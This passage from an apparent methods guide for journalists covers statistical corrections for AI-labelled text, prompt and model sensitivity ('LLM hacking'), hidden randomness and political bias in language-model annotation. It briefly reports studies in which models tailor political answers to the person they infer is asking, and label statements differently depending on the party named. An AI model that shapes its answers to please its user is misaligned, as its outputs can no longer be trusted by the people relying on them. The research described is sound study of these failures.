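In the example, people labelled 400 posts and found that 40 were about race, which gives an estimate of 10 percent, with a margin of 2.9 points, without a model. This estimate is more precise than the corrected figure from the low-recall model, even though that model labelled tens of thousands of posts. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. For a category that makes up a tenth of the collection, the model has to be right about 93 percent of the time both on posts that belong and on posts that don't.

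The formula does poorly because it uses the hand-labelled posts only to measure the model's errors, not to estimate the share itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name that uses them for both. The method subtracts the model's average error in the sample from the share the model flags in the whole collection. In the 400 hand-labelled posts, the high-recall model flags 64 and people find 40, so the model's share is too high by 24 posts in 400, or 6 percentage points. The model flags 16 percent of the whole collection, so the corrected estimate is 10 percent.

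This correction removes some of the sampling error in the hand count. Suppose the random sample contains 50 posts about race instead of 40. The hand count alone would put the share at 12.5 percent. But the model will also flag more posts in that sample, about 73, so its excess is 23 posts, or 5.75 points. Subtracting that from the model's 16 percent leaves just over 10 percent. The method can make this adjustment because the model's labels show that the sample contained more posts about race than usual.

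How much this helps depends on the model. With a poor one, the original method can give a wider interval than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight, normally between zero and one, based on how well they predict the human labels. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the margin under each method. The table applies them to a true share of 10 percent, 400 random hand labels and a collection as large as Musk's. The last column adds a better model with 98.6 percent accuracy.

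| Margin of error, in percentage points | Recall 65%, false alarms 3.9% | Recall 95%, false alarms 7.2% | Recall 95%, false alarms 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Correction formula | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A model that is 93 percent accurate improves an estimate of a single share surprisingly little. Using the better model improves the estimate about as much as adding 2,000 hand labels. Most of its advantage over the other high-recall model comes from fewer false alarms, so a newsroom that wants to count a rare category should usually reduce false alarms first.

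Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled posts are a random sample from the collection the story describes, and that the model is independent of those posts. The independence assumption is another reason not to use the evaluation set when writing the prompt.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give the wrong share when the labeled sample doesn't represent the posts being measured. Suppose a newsroom labels posts from a period when 2 percent were about race, and finds that the high-recall model overstates the share by 7 points. If it subtracts those 7 points in a later period, when 20 percent of posts are about race and the model overstates the share by less than 5 points, it gets about 18 percent instead of 20. The older formula would still give 20, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate had not changed. The older formula is therefore better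 for a newsroom that has to reuse an old evaluation set, and prediction-powered inference is better for one that can draw a fresh sample.

Design-based supervised learning also starts from model labels and corrects them with human ones, but it allows some items a greater chance of being checked than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it for social scientists in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. If a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 posts, a plain random sample of 400 would include only about 40 flagged posts. The newsroom can instead label 200 of the flagged posts (one in five) and 200 of the others (one in 45). Suppose people find 70 false alarms in the first group and eight missed posts in the second. Each false alarm stands for five in the collection and each miss for 45, so the corrected total is 1,000 − (70 × 5) + (8 × 45), or 1,010 posts.

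A newsroom that adds flagged posts to its sample and doesn't weight the results will greatly overestimate its model's recall. In this sample, the model flagged 130 of the 138 posts that truly belong to the category, or 94 percent. After weighting, the estimate is 650 of 1,010, or 64 percent.

In the full method, each item gets a corrected label

g + (R / π)(Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label itself, π is the item's chance of selection, and R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not. In the simplest case, g is the model's own label. A missed post that had one chance in 45 of selection gets a corrected label of 45, which is absurd for a single post but makes the average come out right. Egami and colleagues usually get g from a second statistical model, which predicts the human label from the language model's answer and other facts about the document.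 They train it on one part of the labelled set and apply it to another, so that it never predicts a label it has already seen. With a plain random sample and the model's own label as g, the result for a single share is the same as in prediction-powered inference.

The method's main use is in analyses that relate the labels to something else, such as testing whether one party's politicians insult judges more often after accounting for the year. Uncorrected labels can badly distort the results. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true answer only 40 percent of the time. Because the correction compares the model's labels with human labels across the whole collection, it works even if the model errs more for one group than another.

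The reporter must have the whole collection from the start and know each item's chance of selection, which must be above zero. If a reporter skips all posts with video because they are tedious to check, no formula can show how well the model did on them. The human labels must also be correct. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) notes that correcting for both human and machine errors requires much more complex methods and further assumptions.

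The same paper warns that publishing precision and recall does little to protect a result from the errors they describe, and advises researchers to check first whether the hand-labelled sample is enough by itself. It often is when the goal is to estimate a single percentage. The Post could not have relied on its hand-labelled sample alone, because it also wanted to know when Musk's habits had changed, and 400 labels spread over the 40 months it studied come to only ten a month.

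## How the choice of model and prompt changes the result

An evaluation set measures the errors of one model with one prompt. The newsroom could have picked another model, worded the prompt differently, sent the posts in batches or left out the "unclear" label. Different combinations of these choices, called configurations, can look equally reasonable and still give different findings from the same posts.

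In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) had several models label tweets by members of Congress as civil or uncivil. GPT-5.5-mini wrongly flagged 16 percent of the civil tweets and missed 47 percent of the uncivil ones. Google's Gemma 4 missed fewer uncivil tweets but wrongly flagged more civil ones. A reporter using Gemma would therefore publish a higher count of uncivil tweets.

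Rewording a prompt can also change the labels a model assigns, even when the meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several equivalent versions of one prompt. Swapping in synonyms moved the labels by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, but turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels varied significantly with the wording on tasks that call for interpretation. It proposes measuring agreement between equivalent prompts the way researchers measure agreement between coders.

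### How often the choice leads to a wrong conclusion

The largest study of the problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). The title refers to "p-hacking", in which a researcher keeps trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. By the usual standard, a difference between two groups is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

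Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, all with existing human labels. They ran 18 models on these tasks with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that British Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. The researchers tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. If the conclusions differed, they counted the model's as wrong.

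| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference when the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate when there is no difference and the error rate when there is one. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and the very small Llama model had the highest. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, some configurations had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

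Somebody who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one configuration produced a significant one for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. Even among the seven best models, at least one configuration produced a false difference for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses.

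The 31 percent figure probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a difference is just significant at the 5 percent level with the human labels but just misses significance with the model's labels, the study counts an error, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues found that the two estimates were statistically distinguishable in 58 to 66 percent of the wrong conclusions. The rest may be little more than disagreements about borderline cases.

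### Why prompt style explains so little

The researchers also examined what made a wrong conclusion more likely. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6 percent of the variation they could explain, and distance from the significance threshold accounted for another 10.2 percent. They call nearness to the threshold the strongest predictor, which is fair only if these two factors are combined. The task accounted for 20.8 percent, the model's F1 score for 7.7 percent, and prompt style for about 0.1 percent.

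The analysis found that prompts matter little, even though a handful of them, combined with a choice of models, can produce almost any result. This is partly because it recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so two paraphrases of the same length counted as the same style even if they produced different labels. The best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points in F1 on average, but the analysis attributed any gain in accuracy to the F1 score, not to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15 percent of the variation in errors. Wording affects results, but nobody can tell in advance which wording will give misleading ones.

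Someone trying to mislead doesn't need to know in advance which combination of model and prompt will show a false difference, because they can try many and keep one that does. If each combination has an independent 26 percent chance of showing a false difference, ten attempts will produce at least one 95 percent of the time. In practice, combinations tend to make the same mistakes, which is why even 35 or more combinations of the best models and prompts did not always produce a false difference. A reporter who keeps revising a prompt runs the same risk of finding a false difference, even without intending to deceive anyone.

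### What the 21 remedies achieved

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. The simplest was to use only the human labels. With 100 of them, this cut the rate of false differences to about 10 percent. Another was to use human labels where they existed and the model's labels for everything else. This hardly helped, and the rate stayed between 30 and 38 percent.

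Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also greatly reduced false differences, and one method brought their rate down to the standard 5 percent with only 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Choosing the model that did best on the human labels, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points. How the researchers chose the items for people to label made little difference.

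A newsroom should usually accept a correction that misses some real differences in exchange for fewer false ones. A false difference may end up in a headline about a named politician, while missing a real one leaves the reporter with an inconclusive result.

Human labels alone succeeded in the study, but they may not do so on very large collections. The study's datasets had at most 10,000 items, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of each and sometimes more than half. The same number of labels would cover less than 2 percent of the Musk posts that The Washington Post analysed. The study's labels also came from the same set that defined the right answer, which made agreement more likely.

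### What carries over to a newsroom

The study used regression, but each test compared two groups on one yes-or-no label, much as a newsroom does when it compares two parties or two years. The results apply less directly to a single total, such as the number of posts about race, because a total involves no second group and no threshold.

The risk of a wrong conclusion also fell as the true difference grew, so a near tripling is much less likely to be an artefact than a rise of a tenth. But newsrooms tend to publish the size of a change, and the models estimated size poorly. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40 percent on average, enough to turn a gap of 10 points into one of 6 or 14. Only 2.7 percent of its estimates were within 10 percent of the true size.

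These are averages over every plausible prompt, including some poor ones. A reporter who has tested a prompt on an evaluation set should do better.

### Results from newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in that study are now old, and later work gives a mixed picture. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score occupations' exposure to AI using the same rubric and tasks. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. When the researchers used the scores to estimate AI's effects on county labour markets, one model's scores gave a significantly negative estimate and another's gave a positive but non-significant one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that changing the model could reverse the direction of a result.

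Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used models from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8 to measure simple percentages, which are closer to what newsrooms publish. They gave the models 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 and asked which were written by AI. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so the right answer was none. Across 11 configurations, some deliberately leading, the share labelled "AI" ranged from 0 to 13 percent.

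The 13 percent came from a plain prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews "AI" when it received them one at a time, but labelled 11 to 13 percent "AI" when it received them in batches of ten. A newsroom that sends items in batches should therefore test the model on batches of the same size.

The five newest models never labelled more than 2 percent of the reviews "AI", a clear improvement. Thomas and colleagues report that four of the six newest models still had at least one misleading configuration. But for three of those four, the evidence comes only from a second task, in which the models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. The researchers counted a result as misleading if it was 3 points above the expected 50 percent. With 100 pairs of diaries, a standard test would require 9 points, and only two results in the table were that high.

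Current models can also differ in what they do when the text doesn't contain the answer. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes relied on what they remembered from training, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. Safeguards eliminated the problem in the test. A newsroom labelling statements by famous people still has reason to compare models from different companies.

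### When the same configuration gives different answers

A model can also give different answers when the configuration stays the same. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues) lists several causes. The model may choose its words partly at random, which is the only cause that setting the temperature to zero removes. Small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. The system may route a request through different parts of the model, or the company may have updated the model without saying so. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a measure of the randomness that remains at temperature zero.

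Some of the variation comes from instructions the reporter never sees. Companies often add these before the user's prompt, and they may include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing the date alone could change a model's answers, and that answers were identical from run to run when the date was fixed.

For labelling, rerunning the same model usually changes the results much less than switching models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on political advertisements and got low but very stable F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. A reporter can expect more variation when a model carries out the whole data analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 configurations ten times each on one realistic analysis and found that identical configurations could produce substantively different results.

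Silent updates are a particular danger for stories about trends. Suppose a newsroom labels a senator's posts at the end of every month using a model name that ends in "latest". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that such names always point to the company's newest version. If an update in June makes the model more likely to flag insults, the senator will appear to have become ruder that month. The newsroom can avoid this by using a fixed version and, if that version is retired, relabelling the whole series with its replacement.

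*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that results may shift even when the model version, settings and prompt stay the same, and that averaging several runs assumes the model behaves the same way at all times. It is therefore safer to label both halves of a comparison in the same session, with the items in random order.

### Testing a headline on several configurations

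The best protection is to settle the codebook, model and prompt before seeing the totals. A reporter can do this with the hand-labelled items, which show which configuration is most accurate without revealing whether the totals support the story. The reporter should also list in advance the other configurations to run as checks. Thomas and colleagues point out that checks chosen afterwards offer little protection, since a researcher can report only the ones that agree. Scientists register such plans publicly, but a dated email to an editor would serve much the same purpose.

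Suppose a newsroom wants to report that a governor's attacks on the press have more than doubled. The governor wrote 1,000 posts in each of two years. The newsroom has chosen Model A with its original prompt and listed three alternatives.

| Configuration | Posts flagged, first year | Posts flagged, second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original prompt | 40 | 92 | 2.3 |
| Model A, reworded prompt | 46 | 99 | 2.2 |
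| Model B, original prompt | 38 | 80 | 2.1 |
| Model B, reworded prompt | 85 | 137 | 1.6 |

The headline holds in three configurations but not in the fourth. The newsroom shouldn't settle this by majority vote, because models often make the same mistakes. In the study of congressional tweets, all five language models mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. When at least one model in a pair mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52 percent of the time on average, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. An older kind of classifier, trained on human labels, got 182 of the 298 right. Using different methods is therefore a better check than using several similar models.

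In the governor's case, the reporter can find out which configuration is right by reading the posts on which they disagree. If the fourth configuration flagged everything the first one did, plus 45 more posts in each year, reading those 90 posts takes perhaps an hour. If they only complain about one article, and the codebook excludes such complaints, they are false alarms and the headline stands. If all of them are real attacks, the increase is only 61 percent. Assuming the first configuration's flags are all correct, the headline fails once 12 of the extra posts in each year are real, because the totals are then 52 and 104, which is exactly double.

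If the posts don't settle the question, the newsroom can report that attacks rose by 60 to 130 percent, depending on the method. This range is not a margin of error, because all four configurations could be wrong in the same direction. A bad configuration can also make the range needlessly wide, so the newsroom should decide in advance how accurate a configuration has to be to be included. Correcting each total with the hand-labelled sample should bring the results closer together.

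As a stricter test, Thomas and colleagues suggest writing down the full procedure and running it on the next suitable model to be released. Nobody can have adjusted the prompt to suit a model that doesn't exist yet. Configurations that gave a misleading result with one model did not do so with the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. The median wait was about ten days, which is short enough for a long investigation. A newsroom on a tighter deadline could reserve an existing model for the final run, but this only works if the reporter doesn't try it early.

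Whichever test it uses, the newsroom should keep a record of every run, including the ones it doesn't publish. The record should include the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the date and the model's raw answers. Fang and colleagues note that older versions of commercial models can be difficult to recover. Even without the original model, another person can use the saved answers to repeat every later calculation, which is why *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) archived all of its responses. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Maerz, 2026) uses political speeches to demonstrate free software that reruns a labelling job with the same or another model, compares the results and writes the record automatically. If the newsroom uses a downloadable model, it can also keep a copy and rerun it if the governor disputes the story.

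## Political bias in measurements of politicians

A language model can be accurate on average and give the same answers on every run, but still mislabel one party's words more often than another's. This is called differential error, and it skews a newsroom's count of politicians' insults. A politician who dislikes the count will probably object that the model is left-wing, and can cite many studies in which language models gave left-wing answers to political questionnaires. Those studies record the opinions a model gives when asked, but counting insults doesn't require an opinion. A model may or may not have differential error, whether its questionnaire answers are left-wing or centrist.

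### What political questionnaires measure

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three sets of political questions. All six leaned left on all three. On 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when an added sentence identified the person asking as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when it identified the person as a progressive Democrat.

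Törnberg and Schimmel think the models adjust their answers to whoever they infer is asking. When the researchers gave the models a question with no introduction and asked who had probably written it, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most divisive questions, the models said 75 percent of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. If the models do adjust their answers in this way, they were already giving roughly the answers they would give a progressive, which left little room to move further left. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The models do lean left under the usual test conditions, but the lean is not a fixed property of the model.

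A model's political score also depends on how it is tested. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 propositions, in 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all changed the scores considerably. A model that answers at random lands in the exact centre, so a "centrist" score may only show that the model could not handle the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had eight models answer a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties and also choose sides on referendum proposals. As its title indicates, the models' politics differed between the two tests.

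Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political opinions affect labelling by having models adopt various political personas and detect hate speech. The personas had a modest effect, smaller than that of the model's size or the group the posts attacked. A model's score on a political questionnaire is therefore a poor predictor of how it will count insults.

These audits still give reporters a reason to keep their expectations out of prompts. A prompt that begins "I am investigating the governor's attacks on judges" reveals what the reporter hopes to find. Törnberg and Schimmel tested opinions rather than labels, so their results may not apply to labeling, but leaving the sentence out has no downside.

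### How unequal errors create a gap

Suppose two parties each use a certain kind of rhetoric in 10 percent of their statements. A language model finds 80 percent of these statements for each party, but it wrongly flags more of Party B's other statements.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of statements | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all statements | 8.0% | 8.0% |
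| False alarms, as a share of all statements | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Reported share | 9.8% | 13.4% |

The newsroom would report that Party B uses the rhetoric 37 percent more often, even though the two parties use it equally often. It could truthfully state in its methodology note that the model was 94 percent accurate. Collecting more statements would make the false gap look more reliable, because the gap would stay the same while its margin of error shrank. With 10,000 statements from each party, the margin would be less than one percentage point.

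The reported shares alone do not reveal the problem. If the model had treated both parties as it treats Party A, and Party B had really used the rhetoric in 15 percent of its statements, the reported shares would have been 9.8 percent for Party A and 13.7 percent for Party B. A reader could hardly distinguish these shares from the ones the biased model produced.

Error rates that are the same for both parties cannot create a gap between them where none exists, but they usually make a real gap look smaller. False alarms matter most when a category is rare, so a four-point difference in the false-alarm rate is enough to create the whole gap in the example. Recall would have to differ by 36 points to create a gap that large.

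### When the model knows who is speaking

The most direct evidence that a party's name can change a language model's label comes from *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), which used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Each statement had five versions. One named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3 models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The table shows the average shares implied by the paper's statistical estimates.

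| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 33% |
| Greens | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats | 49% | 27% |
| People's Party | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party | 26% | 50% |

Apart from the party's name, the words were the same in every row. A newsroom that used these models to compare the Greens with the Freedom Party would have found a 30-point gap in positive statements even if the two had published identical manifestos. The People's Party's name had a small effect that could be due to chance in this analysis, though it was significant in one that allowed for differences between statements.

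Human coders showed the same bias in the 2018 study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer that the experiment repeated. The ten coders rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's, while the names of the two centrist parties did not affect their ratings. In a like-for-like comparison, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points for the human coders and by 46 for the models. The 46 is much larger than the 14 in the table because it is the effect on a middling statement, whose label a name can easily change, while the table averages over all 200 statements.

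Those models are now obsolete, but the problem does not seem to disappear as models improve. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models how each sentence portrayed the person. The answer should not depend on the name. In all six languages tested, the models rated sentences more negatively with the names of right-wing and far-right politicians, and more positively with the names of left-wing and centrist ones. Larger versions of the same model were more biased than smaller ones. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, cite a 2026 audit with 1.9 billion data points that found the same bias.

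The closest test on current models asked them to rate arguments rather than label statements. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a study that attributed six short policy arguments to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. But it gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 under CODEPINK's name and 0.72 under the College Republicans'. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. Loi attributes the result to the model marking an argument down when it didn't fit what the organisation would normally say, though the study could not rule out other causes. GPT-4o showed no sizeable effect of this kind on any pair.

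If labels follow the same pattern, the errors will affect the statements that interest reporters most. A senator who breaks with the party on immigration is news, but a model that relies on the senator's reputation may label the speech as following the party line. The effect might be too small to notice in an average over hundreds of ordinary speeches.

The stated source of a text can also completely change a model's answer. Loi recounts a case from an earlier experiment, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a model agreed 85 percent with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when no source was given, and 0 percent when the source was "a person from China". The explanation in the model's output was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. In the same experiment, even the words "a person" could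 shift the scores slightly, so a prompt with a vague attribution is not quite the same as one with none.

### Unequal errors without a name

A model may make more errors for some parties than others even when it isn't told who is speaking. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries for incivility, using only the text. By 2021–22, it rated 12.7 percent of tweets from nationalist and radical-right parties as severely uncivil, compared with 5.6 percent from social democrats and 4.4 percent from conservatives. Model bias against the right could produce such a result, so the researchers checked the errors for each family of parties, using 1,195 tweets labelled by four people who had not seen the model's scores.

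| Party family | Tweets checked | Severe, but missed by the model | Wrongly flagged as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 141 | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Conservative | 304 | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Social democrat | 305 | 9.5% | 2.6% |

Törnberg and Chueri conclude that the model, if anything, underestimates the radical right's incivility. They are right that false alarms could not have produced the result. More than half of the flags on radical-right tweets would have to be wrong to explain the gap with the social democrats, but 84 percent of the model's flags overall were correct in the check.

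The table is much weaker evidence that the model was lenient towards the radical right in particular. Its percentages are shares of all the tweets checked, not of the severe ones, so a party with more severe tweets has more for the model to miss. The radical right also had the highest share of wrong flags. When these are subtracted from the misses, the model's undercount is nearly the same for the radical right (7.1 tweets per 100) and the social democrats (6.9). The radical-right figures are based on 19 misses and nine wrong flags. The researchers also chose three-quarters of the sample from tweets the model had placed just above or below the threshold for "severe", so the percentages do not apply to ordinary tweets.

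A codebook can favour one side even if the model applies it perfectly. Törnberg and Chueri's instructions count both "traitor" and "racist" as severe when a politician uses them against an opponent. If the instructions had listed only one of these words, the comparison between parties would have changed, but the human coders would still have agreed with the model because they followed the same rules. Accuracy tests can't detect this, so the newsroom has to show the codebook to supporters of each party and ask what is missing.

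In a German study, the model's errors changed the order of the parties. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments from the public on the parties' TikTok videos. Six paid online workers and two models labelled 5,000 of these comments as hostile to immigrants or not. A model had selected the comments as relevant to immigration. The table leaves out the Free Democrats, who had only 78 comments.

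| Party that posted the video | Human coders | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 23.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | 24.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| SPD (centre left) | 21.6% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| The Left | 20.7% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 19.2% | 15.7% | 28.9% |

The human coders labeled comments under the AfD's videos hostile slightly more often than those under the SPD's. Both models reversed that order. GPT-5.2 also put the CDU/CSU 16 points above the Greens, while the human coders found a gap of only 5 points. A reporter who relied on GPT-5.2 could have written that the CDU/CSU's audience was unusually hostile, which the human labels barely support.

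The models could not have been reacting to the party's name, because the prompt didn't include it. Subject matter may be part of the explanation. Every version of the models flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Few comments were about borders, so this explains little of the table. But Qwen3.5 also overcounted by 16 points in the much larger group of comments about welfare and economic competition. If one party talks about a subject more than others do, errors on that subject affect its results more. A politician who campaigns on the border could therefore get a higher hostility score than a colleague who is just as hostile about something else.

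The human labels in this study also have weaknesses, since most comments had only one coder and agreement among coders was low (alpha of 0.43 to 0.49). But an expert who relabelled 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels agreed with the human majority on 88 percent of them and with Qwen3.5 on 76 percent. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model flagged a comment that the expert did not.

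### Softened and exaggerated positions

A model can also misjudge how strongly a group holds a position. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models, all well behind today's best, on 280 tweets about abortion. Of these tweets, 67.5 percent opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9 percent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9 percent, largely because the models labelled opponents as having no stance. A party whose politicians nearly all oppose abortion would have looked divided or undecided. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate further, to 37.1 percent, so telling a model to be fair is not a dependable remedy.

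Human coders labelled 43 percent of the tweets as hateful, while Mistral labelled 75 percent as hateful. Zephyr's total matched the human figure of 43 percent only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others.

As with the low-recall model in the earlier example, such errors stop cancelling out when the true share changes. If 20 percent of the posts in one party's online forum were hateful and 60 percent in another's, Zephyr's error rates would produce estimates of 33 and 51 percent. The error rates are the same for both forums, so this is not differential error, but it still makes the first forum look worse than it is and the second look better.

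Models can exaggerate partisanship as well as soften it. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how experts and models labelled 9,830 news articles as left, centre or right. Both tended to place articles that praised Donald Trump or the Republican Party further to the right, and articles that praised Barack Obama or the Democratic Party further to the left. But these effects were roughly two to three times as large for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 as for the experts. Training GPT-4o-mini on expert-labelled examples brought its effects close to those of the experts.

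The untrained models seem to have treated praise for a politician as stronger evidence of ideology than the experts did. They might label a factual report of a good week for Trump as right-wing. A newsroom could trust such a model to identify which way an outlet's coverage of Trump leans, but not to measure how far. Llama also supplied the study's sentiment scores, which may have inflated Llama's own result. That overlap would not explain the similar result for GPT-4o-mini.

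### Removing names

The easiest test for name bias is to label a sample of statements twice, once with the speaker's name and party and once with placeholders such as "[POLITICIAN]" and "[PARTY]". If the gap between the parties' results changes, the model is using the names. The newsroom can then compare both sets of labels with those from human coders, separately for each party, to see whether the names make the model's labels more or less accurate.

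A statement can reveal its source even after names are removed. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names, parties, campaign hashtags and account names in 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders. Many posts still revealed their source, for example by speaking on behalf of the government. A simple keyword check found that 46 percent would be implausible coming from at least one of the three leaders, and it missed more such cases than it caught. The researchers also had to leave in the names of other politicians, because many posts about corruption would have made little sense without them. Models also pick up subtler clues. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that they associate "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift" with a writer's politics, as well as "abortion" and "climate".

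Another serious objection to removing names at all is that a fair reader would want to know who is speaking. "This government has betrayed you" is an attack on an opponent if the leader of the opposition says it, but either sarcasm or major news if a minister does. Loi argues more generally that ignoring the source is a choice with drawbacks rather than a neutral starting point, because who makes a claim, and what they stand to lose by making it, can be evidence about the claim.

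How much a coder needs to know about the speaker depends on the category. A coder can decide whether a post names a judge or contains a swear word without knowing anything about the speaker. To decide whether the post attacks an opponent, the coder needs to know which side the speaker is on, but not the speaker's name. The prompt can include the sentence "The speaker belongs to the opposition", which supplies that fact while conveying less of the speaker's reputation than a name would.

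The Austrian statements are a harder case because a voter who knows the Freedom Party may reasonably expect its "modern and objective immigration policy" to mean fewer immigrants. That knowledge is relevant to a story about what the party intends, but if the story is supposed to measure what the manifesto says, a label based on the party's reputation makes the finding circular. The newsroom would be presenting the model's existing association between the party and hostility to immigration as evidence that the manifesto sounds hostile.

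Replacing real names with invented ones is a useful compromise, since the sentence still reads naturally. When Elbouanani and colleagues did this, the models became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, which suggests that the real names had hurt the models' performance more than they helped it. But they had deliberately chosen sentences that would make sense with any politician's name, where the politician's identity was least likely to matter.

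### Swapping speakers

Removing a name shows whether the model uses it, but not which party the name helps. To find that out, the newsroom can have the model label each statement twice, once under each party's name. Because the statement's wording is the same both times, any consistent difference between the labels must come from the attribution.

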